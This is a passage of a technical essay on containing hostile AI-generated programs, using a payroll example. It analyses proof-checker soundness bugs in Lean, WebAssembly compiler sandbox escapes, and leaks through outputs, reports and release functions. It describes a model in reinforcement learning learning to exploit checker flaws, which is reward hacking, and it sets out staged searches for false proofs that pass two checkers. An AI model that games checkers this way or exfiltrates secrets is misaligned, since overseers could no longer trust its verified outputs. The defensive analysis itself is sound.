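It follows that every step of $I$ satisfies $\Pi_I$, whichever actions the model chooses. By the second premise, any run of $I$ starts in a state that corresponds to the starting state of $M$. Applying the third premise to each step in turn produces a run of $M$ with the same actions. Each step of that run satisfies $\Pi_M$ by the first premise, so each step of the original run satisfies $\Pi_I$ by the fourth.

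The researchers applied this to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent as a graph of tasks, where each action determines the next task. Its interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read only under a workspace directory, call only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two sample agents, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through an agent in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny then translated the verified loop into Python.

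In the proved lemma, the condition on file access is that each path "starts with" the workspace directory. This appears to be an ordinary text comparison. If so, and the workspace is `/payroll`, the condition also accepts `/payroll/../etc/passwd` and `/payroll-archive/2025.csv`, which are both outside the workspace. The host would then also need to enforce a rule like WASI's. The tool condition has a similar limit, because it guarantees that a tool is on the list but doesn't restrict what the tool does.

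The result also depends on *effect exclusivity*, the assumption that every external effect available to the agent passes through the modelled interface. The assumption is plausible for an agent that only emits actions for the loop to carry out, but it fails if the agent's Python code runs in the same process as the loop, because that code can open files directly. WebAssembly fits the assumption better, since a module can have external effects only through its imports. An operator could run the payroll program as a WebAssembly module and prove the functions behind those imports correct.

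The policy judges one step at a time, so it cannot express noninterference, which compares different runs.

### Checking the result

The program is allowed to return an answer, so the host has to treat that answer as data from a hostile source. If the answer is a number, the host can check its type and range. Suppose last month's total was 25 million, and the host accepts only totals within 1% of that, rounded to the nearest thousand. This leaves 501 possible answers, or just under nine bits. But 501 answers are enough to encode any salary up to 500,000 to the nearest thousand, and the host would still accept a false total within the range.

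Some results are much easier to check than to produce. If a program plans how to pay 500 employees from several accounts in the fewest transfers, trusted code can confirm that each employee receives the right amount and that no account is overdrawn. This check doesn't depend on how the program found the plan. It is harder to check that the plan uses the fewest possible transfers, but an unnecessary transfer does less harm than a wrong payment or an overdrawn account.

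Reports need stricter rules, because other software interprets them. If a report is a web page, the program can add an image whose address contains the director's salary. When someone opens the report, their browser will request the image and send the salary to the attacker, even if the sandbox has no network connection. In a spreadsheet, a cell that begins with an equals sign can run as a formula. The host can avoid both problems by accepting only numbers and inserting them into its own template.

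Files that a program leaves behind carry the same risk. Wasmtime does not let programs create symbolic links to absolute paths. As sunfishcode (2023) explains in *Add a WASI test for a creating an abs*, such links could trick other code into opening files that the program cannot reach. The program itself could not follow the link, but a backup tool with wider permissions might.

### Releasing part of a secret

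When an answer depends on secrets, trusted code should compute the part that leaves the confinement. In the design by Odersky and colleagues, a user with clearance may hold the permission to unwrap a classified value. A host could use that permission inside a function `release_total(payroll)` that adds the original salaries itself, so the generated program cannot substitute the director's salary for the total.

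A release function that lets the program choose the group can also reveal individual salaries. Suppose `release_total` accepts any group of at least 100 employees. A program can request the total for all 500 and then for everyone except Ann, and subtract to get her salary. Both groups meet the size limit. The host could permit only fixed groups, such as departments with many employees, and keep a record of what it has released. The record has to cover all of a generator's programs, since one program could request the first total and another the second.

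### Generated code that leaves the sandbox

The result may itself be a program. Suppose the company asks the model for a new payroll module, tests it in a sandbox and installs it on the accounting server. The sandbox limits what the module can do during the tests, but not what it does on the server. A hostile module can also behave correctly until it finds a network connection or a real bank account.

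The company can keep the module confined by giving it the same narrow interface on the server. Moving a WebAssembly module to another host does not guarantee the same interface, because an import called `send` might write to a test log on one host and contact a bank on the other. Alternatively, the company can require a proof about the module's code. The proof remains valid on the server if the server meets its preconditions and the server's functions behave as the proof assumes.

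The same applies to less obvious kinds of code. Adam and colleagues mention that an agent's tools should probably not write to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that a Linux shell runs when it starts. The sandbox treats a line added to that file only as text, but the line runs with the user's full permissions the next time the user opens a terminal. Build scripts and scheduled tasks work similarly, so the host should let a generated program create them only if it would also let the program run the commands inside them.

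## Whether the checker can be trusted

A host that requires a proof with each program runs its proof checker on input from the party it distrusts. If the payroll company's checker has a flaw, a hostile generator could get an incorrect program accepted by submitting a file that exploits the flaw.

### Why proof checkers have a small kernel

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Checking a proof is therefore a kind of type checking, and the part of Lean that does it is the *kernel*. The statement `False` is a type with no values, so it should have no proof.

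Finding a proof takes far more code than checking one. Lean's users rely on *tactics*, programs that search for proofs, and tactics have many bugs. Most of these bugs are harmless because a tactic must produce a complete proof, which the kernel then checks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a fix for a tactic that could treat two forms of the same number as different values. In one case the tactic built a wrong proof, and the kernel rejected it.

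Nothing checks the kernel in the same way. If it accepts a single proof of `False`, the generator can use that proof like a false axiom to "prove" anything, such as that a program returns the total when it actually returns the director's salary. A flaw that allows this is called a *soundness bug*.

Lean's kernel is also larger than the six-page checker that Schneider and his co-authors mention. It has built-in rules for *inductive types*, which define data such as lists and trees, and relies on a separate library for arithmetic on large whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* questions this design but acknowledges that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

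### Errors in the logic and errors in the program

A kernel can accept a proof of `False` because the rules of its logic contradict each other. Every checker that follows those rules correctly would accept the same proof, so a second checker would not help. If the rules are consistent but the kernel fails to follow them, a second checker might catch the error.

Mathematicians have a model of Lean's logic inside standard set theory, extended with an unlimited supply of very large sets. If that set theory is free of contradictions, so is Lean's logic. But the model covers only the rules as written on paper, which leave out the kernel's caches and shortcuts.

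*Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an attempt to close this gap by writing a second version of the kernel in Lean and proving that it follows the rules. The project has proved parts of the kernel correct and found one soundness bug, which the developers fixed, but the proofs about inductive types are still incomplete. Even a finished proof would rely on Lean to check it correctly, although honest authors are unlikely to trigger an obscure kernel bug by accident.

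### The flaws found in 2026

In March 2026, a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 and tips from experts found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The same search found none in Lean's official kernel. Finding none was weak evidence that Lean is sound, because Lean had several flaws that were still undiscovered.

On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Lean files can contain code that runs while Lean compiles them, and the flaw let such code make the kernel accept a false proof if both ran in the same process. The developers did not consider this a new danger, because hostile code in the same process already had simpler ways to do the same.

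A more serious case began three days later, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Lean accepted the disproof, which had no missing steps, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

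*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, from the website of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that for some inductive types, the kernel builds a simplified definition and checks that. Certain parameters disappeared in the simplification, so the kernel never checked them. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

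Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that the official kernel already accepted the faulty definition in version 4.28.0, several releases earlier.

On August 21, Lean's developers released fixes for three more routes to `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them, using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes three different kinds of fault:

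- *A cache changed the kernel's answers.* The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes misses a match. If the test had matched A with B and B with C, the cache also treated A and C as equal, even when the test itself did not. The kernel's answer could therefore depend on which questions had come before.
- *The kernel treated an unresolved question as a "no".* When it could not tell whether an expression was a statement, it should have rejected the input. Instead it assumed the expression was not one and skipped a safeguard.
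- *A counter overflowed.* Lean counts the references to each object in memory so that it knows when to free the object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a hostile input could make the counter overflow and corrupt the kernel's data.

The same release began requiring a newer version of GMP, the library that handles large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept wrong results. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that the three reported faults need deliberately constructed input. They therefore pose little risk to someone who checks only their own work, but they are a concern for a host that checks a generator's proofs.

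In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described a flaw outside the kernel. When a function that extracts part of a text was given an enormous starting position, its definition in Lean's logic gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original. A proof that used both results could derive a contradiction, but it needed an extra axiom that the compiled result was correct, so a host with a fixed list of axioms would have rejected it.

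Lean's developers repaired eight soundness faults in the kernel and the code around it between July 22 and August 21, counting related fixes in the August 10 release. AI models may have become able to find such faults, which would explain the sudden run of discoveries. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the July 28 fix, suggested this explanation for the Collatz case.

### Comparator and separate processes

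The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It recommends checking them with *comparator*, a tool designed for files assumed to be malicious.

To use it, the payroll company writes a *challenge* file with the statement it wants proved, and the generator submits a *solution* file. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package directory, describes the procedure:

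1. Comparator compiles the two files separately, each in a sandbox with restricted access to the machine.
2. It exports the resulting definitions and proofs in a plain text format.
3. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the solution proves the company's statement and that every definition the statement uses is unchanged.
4. It rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside the company's list.
5. It passes the exported proof to the official kernel and, if the company turns on the option, to nanoda as well.

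The sandbox is necessary because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code. Without it, a solution could rewrite the challenge file so that the company checks an easier statement, or replace the checker.

Exporting the proof as text protects against corrupted data in memory. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, showed how a malformed number could make the kernel accept two contradictory comparisons. A proof using this flaw passed two other checking tools, SafeVerify and lean4checker, because they load Lean's compiled files directly into memory. Comparator rejected the proof because the export turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, so the proof no longer worked.

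The July 22 flaw could not affect comparator either, because the hostile code never runs in the same process as the kernel. The Collatz flaw could affect it, because a faulty definition is exported unchanged. Separate processes keep an attacker's code away from the checker, but the checker must still check the attacker's proof correctly.

Comparator also makes the company depend on native isolation again. A generator that can escape the sandbox during compilation can attack the company's machine before checking starts. The company could reduce this risk by compiling the solution on a disposable virtual machine and moving only the exported text to the machine that checks it.

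Comparator is also limited when it checks programs, because it was designed for theorems, where the company supplies the whole statement. For a payroll program, the generator also has to supply a definition, the program itself. Comparator checks that the program has the right name and type and that the required theorem about it holds, so the company still has to write a strong enough specification.

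### Two checkers and one author

A second checker helps if it rejects proofs that the first wrongly accepts. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one random invalid proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that both accept the same random invalid proof is

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

This is a reasonable estimate for a careless generator whose mistakes are unrelated to the checkers' weak points. But multiplying the chances is valid only if the checkers' errors are independent. If the second checker is a copy of the first, both accept the same proofs and the chance remains one in a thousand.

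The calculation fails for a different reason when the generator chooses the proof. Imagine a collection of a million invalid proofs. Each checker accepts 1,000 of them, and one proof gets past both. A generator that picks at random will submit that proof once in a million attempts on average. A generator that has found that proof will succeed every time, even if the collection holds a billion proofs. The host is safe only if such a proof is hard to find or does not exist.

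A generator that can run the checkers itself may find it quickly. In the arena's test of the Collatz flaw, the official kernel took 31 milliseconds and nanoda took two. At those speeds, trying all million proofs would take about nine hours.

The generator can do much better by searching in stages. It first looks for a flaw in one checker, which takes about 1,000 attempts. It then keeps that flaw and varies the rest of the proof until the other checker accepts it too, which takes about 1,000 more. If $p$ and $q$ are the two error rates, the expected number of attempts is roughly

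$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 2{,}000 \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \frac{1}{pq} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

Real soundness bugs are far rarer than one in a thousand, but the same saving is possible whenever the first flaw leaves the author enough freedom to exploit the second. The Collatz disproof worked this way. The official kernel ignored certain parameters, so the author could put anything there. Nanoda checked them, but its old version had an unrelated flaw, which an expression in the disproof exploited.

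Nanoda's developer had fixed that flaw a week before the Lean flaw was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the public report about nanoda. An attacker can read such reports and look for hosts that have not updated, so a host that uses two checkers has to keep both up to date.

Nanoda's results on the other faults show how much a second checker can help:

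| Fault in the official kernel | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (the Collatz case) | Current version rejected it; week-old version accepted the disproof |
| Cache that changed answers | Rejected both known exploits |
| Unresolved question treated as "no" | Accepted the false proof |
| Counter overflow | Unaffected |

The third row is the most worrying because one false proof passed both checkers by exploiting the same flaw in each, even though Nanoda has its own code in a different programming language. Separate developers can make the same mistake, perhaps because they work from the same description or consult the same original program.

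Checkers that share code are more likely to share errors. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the Lean4Lean project's checker comes directly from the official kernel and "likely shares some implementation bugs with it". The two did share the Collatz flaw. However, Lean's developers believe lean4lean does not have the flaw in the third row, so even a closely related checker can catch an error that a more independent one misses.

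### The kernel arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs many checkers on the same tests. In the round with version 4.35.0 of the official kernel, 36 checkers took part, including ones written in Haskell, COBOL and assembly language. The tests included 97 invalid proofs, which a checker should reject, and 150 valid ones.

The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Nine other checkers each accepted at least one, for a total of 29 wrong acceptances. Six of the nine accepted the same proof. This would have been extremely unlikely if the errors had been spread at random over the 97 proofs, because an average of 0.3 checkers would then have accepted each one. Some of these six checkers appear from their names to be versions of the same checker, but the six come from at least four separate projects.

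The arena turns each known flaw into a permanent test, so a developer can see whether a new checker repeats an old mistake. One checker in that round still accepted the definition behind the Collatz disproof. The arena cannot test for flaws that nobody has found, so a perfect score does not prove that a checker is sound. Checkers can also be too strict. Lean4lean accepted none of the invalid proofs but rejected seven valid ones.

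Running several checkers takes little time for short proofs. The official kernel finished most of the small tests in about 32 milliseconds each. For Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, the official kernel took 33.7 minutes of computing time, nanoda took 16 minutes, and the fastest checker took just over one minute. A host could therefore require each proof to pass several checkers with separate code, though this would sometimes delay a valid program.

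The host could also limit what the proofs may contain. Inductive types caused several of the 2026 flaws, and a proof about adding salaries probably needs no complicated new ones. A host that rejects them depends on less of the kernel's code. Similarly, Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler definitions and checks those, and it caught both exploits of the faulty cache. Lean's ordinary front end would also have caught the Collatz error if the definition had passed through it as source code, so sending exported definitions back through it could provide another check.

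### Training against a checker

AI companies have a strong reason to train models on Lean. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most tasks need a person or another model to judge success, but Lean's proof checker does this automatically.

A soundness bug would distort this training. Suppose a model finds legitimate proofs for one in a hundred hard problems, and in one attempt it happens to find a way to prove `False`. The same trick works on every problem, including impossible ones, so training would quickly favour it over legitimate proofs. The model would also learn a general habit of looking for flaws in the checker, which might remain after the bug was fixed.

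There is reason to expect Lean's checker to become more trustworthy. People who attack Lean openly report what they find, and its developers respond quickly. They pushed the Collatz fix an hour after the report. In the Trail of Bits case, they merged a fix for the memory error in about three hours, although the mismatch behind the false proof took five days. Each fix makes the next attack harder, and the August releases also added checks that guard against whole classes of error, such as one that verifies the rules the kernel generates for inductive types. A kernel is a finite program, and the exported proof is inert text that experts can examine in many ways. After the Collatz case, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

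The pessimistic reading is that a flaw can be fixed only after someone reports it. Three days passed between the publication of the Collatz disproof and the bug report, and the flaw was much older. If a model finds a flaw during training, nobody will report it unless the developers notice. OpenAI's agent also produced two different exploits from one reported flaw, so finding a flaw and turning it into a false proof no longer requires a rare human expert.

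The eight repairs in one month of 2026 could mean either that researchers were working through a limited number of old bugs or that better models will keep finding deeper ones. If stronger models searched openly for a long period and found nothing, that would support the first, more optimistic reading. The Lean release notes attribute Selsam's discoveries to adversarial testing, which is the kind of search that could provide such evidence.

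Developers can make the optimistic outcome more likely by including false statements among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, they know the checker has a flaw and can report it before continuing. A capable model might learn to recognise the false statements, so developers would also have to examine a sample of the ordinary proofs.

The payroll company is less likely to notice a false proof than the mathematicians who saw the Collatz disproof. A solution to a famous problem attracts experts who suspect a trick, but nobody would closely examine yet another proof that a payroll program adds up salaries correctly. The company should therefore run accepted programs behind the same narrow interface it would use for programs without proofs. This limits the damage from a flaw in the checker to a wrong total, rather than the loss of the whole payroll.

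## Whether the compiler and runtime keep the guarantee

A processor can run WebAssembly or Lean only after a compiler has translated it into machine code, which relies on a runtime for services such as memory. If the compiler mistranslates the payroll program, the host can approve a harmless program and then run a harmful one. The theorems about the language remain true, but they don't cover the mistranslated machine code.

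### One load, from WebAssembly to machine code

In the payroll module described earlier, the instruction `i32.load offset=32` reads a four-byte salary. If the program supplies the index $k$ and the memory has $m$ bytes, the engine must allow the load only when $k + 36 \le m$. A compiler for x86-64, the processor family in most PCs, could translate the load like this:

```
mov  ecx, ecx            ; clear the upper half of rcx
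cmp  rcx, rdx            ; compare k with m - 36
ja   trap                ; stop if k is larger
mov  eax, [rbx+rcx+32]   ; load the salary
```

The register `rbx` holds the address where the module's memory starts, `rdx` holds $m - 36$, and `ecx` is the lower half of `rcx`. The first instruction ensures that the 64-bit register `rcx` holds exactly the 32-bit index $k$. An engine that relies on a guard region leaves out the comparison and the jump, so its safety depends entirely on `rcx` being below $2^{32}$.

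A flaw from 2021 broke that assumption. Fastly, which runs its customers' WebAssembly programs on its own servers, explains in *Prevent Wasm Compiler Bugs Early* that it used guard regions without run-time bounds checks. Its compiler was Cranelift, also the default in Wasmtime. Cranelift omitted the instruction that clears the upper half of the index's register when an earlier addition had already cleared it. *Memory access due to code generation flaw in Cranelift module*, also from Fastly, describes how the compiler, if it ran short of registers, saved the index to the stack and later reloaded it as a signed number. The index 4,294,967,280 is $2^{32} - 16$, and the same 32 bits read as a signed number mean $-16$, so a load from that index would read from an address 16 bytes before the start of the module's memory.

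A hostile module could reach up to 2 GiB backwards this way, into another customer's sandbox. Fastly found the flaw after noticing odd behaviour in a module that a security researcher had uploaded, and it found no module that had exploited the flaw. The comparison in the example would have stopped the load, because the processor compares the two registers as unsigned numbers and so treats $-16$ as a very large number.

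A bounds check does not help if the compiler calculates the address twice and gets different results. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Cranelift on ARM64. A single ARM64 load instruction can shift an index left and add it to the base address. Cranelift used this shortcut for shifts by a suitable fixed amount, but it masked the amount incorrectly when testing whether it was suitable.

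As an illustration, suppose the faulty mask keeps only the last five bits of the shift amount. A program shifts $2^{30}$ left by 35 places to get an address. The result is $2^{65}$, which does not fit into 64 bits and wraps around to 0, so the bounds check passes. In binary, 35 is `100011`, and its last five bits are 3. The compiler therefore builds a load that shifts by 3 places, and the processor reads from

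$$2^{30} \times 2^{3} = 2^{33}$$

which is 8 GiB past the start of the module's memory. By choosing other numbers, the program could read and write anywhere in the host's memory.

### The advisories of April 9, 2026

Wasmtime's developers fixed that flaw on April 9, 2026, along with eleven others. The Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime, reports in *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) that the team found eleven of the twelve with language models in a three-week effort. The models searched the code for possible flaws, and the system then tried to confirm each one by producing a working exploit.

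| Severity | Part of Wasmtime | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (9.0) | Winch compiler | access outside the sandbox |
| Critical (9.0) | Cranelift on ARM64 | access outside the sandbox |
| Moderate (6.9) | text conversion | read outside the allowed memory |
| Moderate (6.1) | Winch compiler | wrong result when a table grows |
| Moderate (6.1) | text conversion | write outside the allowed memory, or a crash |
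| Moderate (5.9) | text conversion | host crash |
| Moderate (5.9) | Winch compiler | host crash when a program fills a table |
| Moderate (5.6) | conversion of flag values | host crash |
| Moderate (4.1) | Cranelift on x86-64 | crash, or an unused read outside the sandbox |
| Low (2.3) | Winch compiler | leak of host data with 64-bit tables |
| Low (2.3) | memory allocator | leak of data between module instances |
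| Low | version 43.0.0 only | separate flaw that a user reported |

Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, the combination that most production systems have used. On ARM64, the Cranelift flaw required a module with a 64-bit memory and a host that had turned off Wasmtime's mitigations for Spectre, an attack on the processor's speculative execution. Julia's *Wasmtime* advisory notes that 64-bit memories and the mitigations are on by default, so a host with default settings was safe from this flaw.

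The Winch compiler prioritises compilation speed over optimisation, and an operator has to select it explicitly. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026), the developers had a working exploit for Winch's critical flaw on ARM64, but the same mistake might be impossible to exploit on x86-64. Docker's *CVE-2026-34987* adds that the flaw was exploitable regardless of guard regions.

The moderate flaw in Cranelift on x86-64 was that compiled code loaded 16 bytes where the program needed eight. Docker's *CVE-2026-34944* explains that it affected only hosts with the SSE3 processor instructions disabled, and that the program could not access the extra bytes. NixOS's *Wasmtime segfault or unused out-of-sandbox load with f64.copysign operator on x86-64* describes a very similar fault in the code for another instruction, which the developers had fixed in January. In both cases, guard pages limited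 the harm to a crash.

A payroll host on x86-64 with default settings therefore faced no known sandbox escape from this batch, but it might still have crashed. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026041013* (2026) reports that one of the text-conversion flaws would typically have stopped the whole host process under default settings. A payroll program that returns only an integer does not need the text-conversion functions.

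Existing tests had missed these flaws because of gaps in *fuzzing*, which runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Wasmtime relies on Google's OSS-Fuzz service for continuous fuzzing, and that service has no ARM64 machines. Wasmtime's unit tests for text conversion used both valid and invalid text, but its fuzzing used only valid text, and a hostile program would send invalid text.

### A verified rule with a flaw in it

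Researchers had already formally verified the part of Cranelift that contained the critical ARM64 flaw. Cranelift chooses machine instructions by applying *lowering rules*, each of which has a pattern to look for and a replacement. To verify a rule, researchers describe the meaning of both sides as formulas, and an SMT solver searches for inputs on which the two sides differ. For the illustrative load above, with base address $b$, index $k$ and shift amount $a$, the solver would have to establish that

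$$\forall b, k, a.\;\; \mathrm{matches}(a) \Rightarrow b + (k \ll a) = b + (k \ll 3)$$

where $\ll$ means a left shift in 64-bit arithmetic. With the five-bit mask, $a = 35$ matches, and $k = 2^{30}$ makes the two sides differ by 8 GiB.

*Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection* (VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2024) presented Crocus, the first verifier for instruction selection in Cranelift. Crocus reproduced three known bugs, one with a severity of 9.9, and found two new ones. Its successor, Arrival, can also check rules for memory access and floating-point numbers. *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) applied Arrival to the ARM64 rules that WebAssembly 1.0 needs. A single translation can apply a dozen rules in a row, so Arrival checks whole chains of them.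 It verified 10,807 of 10,834 cases, and the solver ran out of time on the other 27.

Arrival also found an error that Crocus had passed as correct. An 8-bit signed number ranges from $-128$ to $127$, so dividing $-128$ by $-1$ has no valid result and should cause a trap. Cranelift tested for $-128$ by subtracting 1 and checking for an overflow, but it did the subtraction with 32 bits, where the result is $-129$ and does not overflow, so the program continued with a wrong answer. WebAssembly has no 8-bit arithmetic, so the error did not endanger its sandbox.

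The critical flaw entered Cranelift in Wasmtime 32.0.0. Nobody had updated the formal model to include that version's changes, so the proofs were correct for the older rules but did not cover the newer ones that users were running. When the developers updated the model in 2026, the verifier detected the flaw that the language models had found.

Judging by Wasmtime's version numbers, the flaw was in released versions for about a year. *Wasmtime 28.0* (Bytecode Alliance) describes a release from December 2024, and *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-02-24* (Crichton, 2026) announced version 42.0.0 for February 24, 2026, which is an average of one version a month. At that rate, 32.0.0, the first version with the flaw, came out in April 2025. The flaw was in twelve major versions, from 32 to 43, and the developers issued fixes for only three of them. Anyone using version 41, for instance,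 had to move to a newer one.

Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime 26.0* lists initial support for the verifier Crocus about six months before the flaw appeared, but Crocus could not check memory instructions, so it would not have caught the flaw. Arrival could check them, but it was still a separate project. In January, in a discussion that Jang (2026) started, *The new rule verifier*, VanHattum said the researchers hoped to add Arrival to Wasmtime in the spring. After the April flaws, the Bytecode Alliance promised to add Arrival sooner and to run it automatically on every change to the rules. Running time is not an obstacle, since a full run with a limit of 60 seconds per query takes about ten minutes on a desktop workstation.

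The Bytecode Alliance's post is also too broad in saying that Cranelift's code generator "has been formally verified". Arrival's study covered only one processor family and left out Cranelift's general optimisations, control flow and vector instructions. The day after the April release, myunbin (2026), in *wasmtime / PR #13031 [Cranelift] resolves #13306, delete* proposed removing faulty rules from the general optimisations. Those rules could produce code that added a 16-bit number to a 32-bit one, which Cranelift's internal consistency check rejected.

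### Wasmtime since April

Later discoveries make it hard to believe that few serious flaws remained after the April search, even though it found little after its first week and nothing new after its second. A release on May 21 fixed a high-severity flaw, according to *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026). The file-permission errors described earlier also became public that year.

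In October, the developers fixed two more critical sandbox escapes in Cranelift. Delgado (2026), in *Wasmtime Patches Two Critical Sandbox Escapes*, gives each a severity of 9.9 and lists the fixed versions as 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4 and 50.0.0. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) describes only one as limited to ARM64, so x86-64 hosts may also be affected this time.

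OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026) classifies the ARM64 flaw as an error in control flow, which Arrival's study had left for future work. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026) attributes the other flaw to a number that silently overflows during compilation, in versions before 36.0.19 and 43.0.0. If that range is complete, the newest releases had lacked the flaw since about March, while version 36, an older release still receiving security fixes, kept it for another seven months. Operators who choose an old version for stability may therefore not get one with fewer flaws.

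### A compression library with proofs

Lean programs depend on a compiler and runtime too. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems covers any data $d$ smaller than 1 GiB and any compression level $l$:

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, l)) = d$$

The April 2026 study *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested how well the library withstood an attack. Its author removed the proofs and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified, then gave the agent the rest along with testing tools. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 executions. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two bugs in places the proofs did not cover.

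The first bug was in the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, which had no specification or proof. An archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive that listed its contents as several exabytes crashed the program.

The second was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To create an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime requests $n + 24$ bytes, because each array starts with a 24-byte header. The calculation uses 64-bit numbers. If an archive claims the largest possible size, $n = 2^{64} - 1$, the sum wraps around:

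$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and reads the file's contents into memory past the end of that space. Every version of Lean up to that time had the flaw, and a five-line Lean program could trigger it.

In the Hacker News discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), the commenter ctmnt objected that the study had found no errors in the code that had proofs. This is correct and matches the study's own conclusion. The result is good evidence that the proofs worked, since C libraries for ZIP files have a long history of memory errors. But an operator runs the whole program, including the parts without proofs. If the payroll company unpacked uploaded archives with lean-zip, the overflow would have endangered its server even though every theorem was true.

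The theorem also gives little assurance about hostile input, because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker would write a damaged file by hand. Compression and decompression functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it too. The library has other proofs, including some about the compression format, but this theorem alone cannot establish that unpacking a stranger's file is safe. A version that Lean (2026) presented in June lets the caller limit the output size, which helps against a small file that expands enormously.

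### Verified compilers, verified rules and checked machine code

The most thorough remedy is a compiler that has been proved correct, such as CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program specifies. An earlier study, cited by the lean-zip author, tested CompCert with randomly generated programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations.

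CompCert's theorem does not guarantee that hostile code stays confined, because it does not cover C programs that write outside an array. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) point out in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* that WebAssembly's rules require an out-of-bounds access to trap, so a correct compiler would also preserve the sandbox.

They proved confinement directly instead, with a WebAssembly compiler called vWasm. If $c'$ is the machine code that vWasm produces and $s$ is a valid starting state, the theorem says that

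$$\forall n.\;\; \mathrm{ok}(\mathrm{steps}(n, c', s))$$

In other words, no input program, even a malicious one, touches memory outside its sandbox, however many steps it runs. Most of the compiler can be wrong without affecting the theorem, because a separate pass adds the protection and only that pass needs a proof. A mistake elsewhere might give the company a wrong total, but the program would stay in its sandbox. vWasm usually masks addresses, as LFI does, instead of causing a trap.

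The same researchers built rWasm, which translates WebAssembly into Rust without `unsafe` code and relies on the Rust compiler to enforce memory safety. They trusted Rust partly because they believed its developers treated every soundness bug as an urgent security flaw, but the Rust Project promises less in its current policy. Those bugs would still be hard for a hostile generator to trigger, because rWasm writes the Rust code itself and uses only simple types.

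VeriWasm checks the finished machine code, as Native Client's verifier did. It accepts the output of an ordinary WebAssembly compiler, which is harder to analyse than the output of the special compiler Native Client required. VeriWasm missed the 2021 flaw that turned an index into a negative number, because its specification handled signed numbers incorrectly.

| Approach | What must be correct | Cost | Coverage |
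|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | proof assistant, definitions of C and machine code, unverified parts | very high development effort, slower programs | meaning of C programs without undefined behaviour |
| vWasm | F\* (its proof language), Z3 solver, OCaml, processor model, assembler | about two person-years, slower than unverified compilers | confinement of every program it compiles |
| rWasm | Rust compiler | about one person-month, competitive speed | memory safety of every program it compiles |
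| Arrival | rest of Cranelift, solvers, Arm's processor description, 160 hand-written specifications | about ten minutes per run | most ARM64 lowering rules for WebAssembly 1.0 |
| VeriWasm | the checker and its specification | a separate checker for each processor family, some valid programs rejected | finished machine code of each program |

The development times for vWasm and rWasm come from the researchers' slides, also titled *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*.

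Arrival is the easiest of these to add to an existing engine, but it leaves the most code unverified. A check on the finished machine code covers the whole compiler and could run alongside Arrival. The two would fail together only if both modeled the same instruction incorrectly, which the 2021 flaw and the duplicated Lean kernel error suggest is possible. Speed hardly matters for the payroll program, so the company could also use an interpreter, which carries out WebAssembly instructions one at a time without compiling the program to machine code. Watt has built one with a machine-checked proof.

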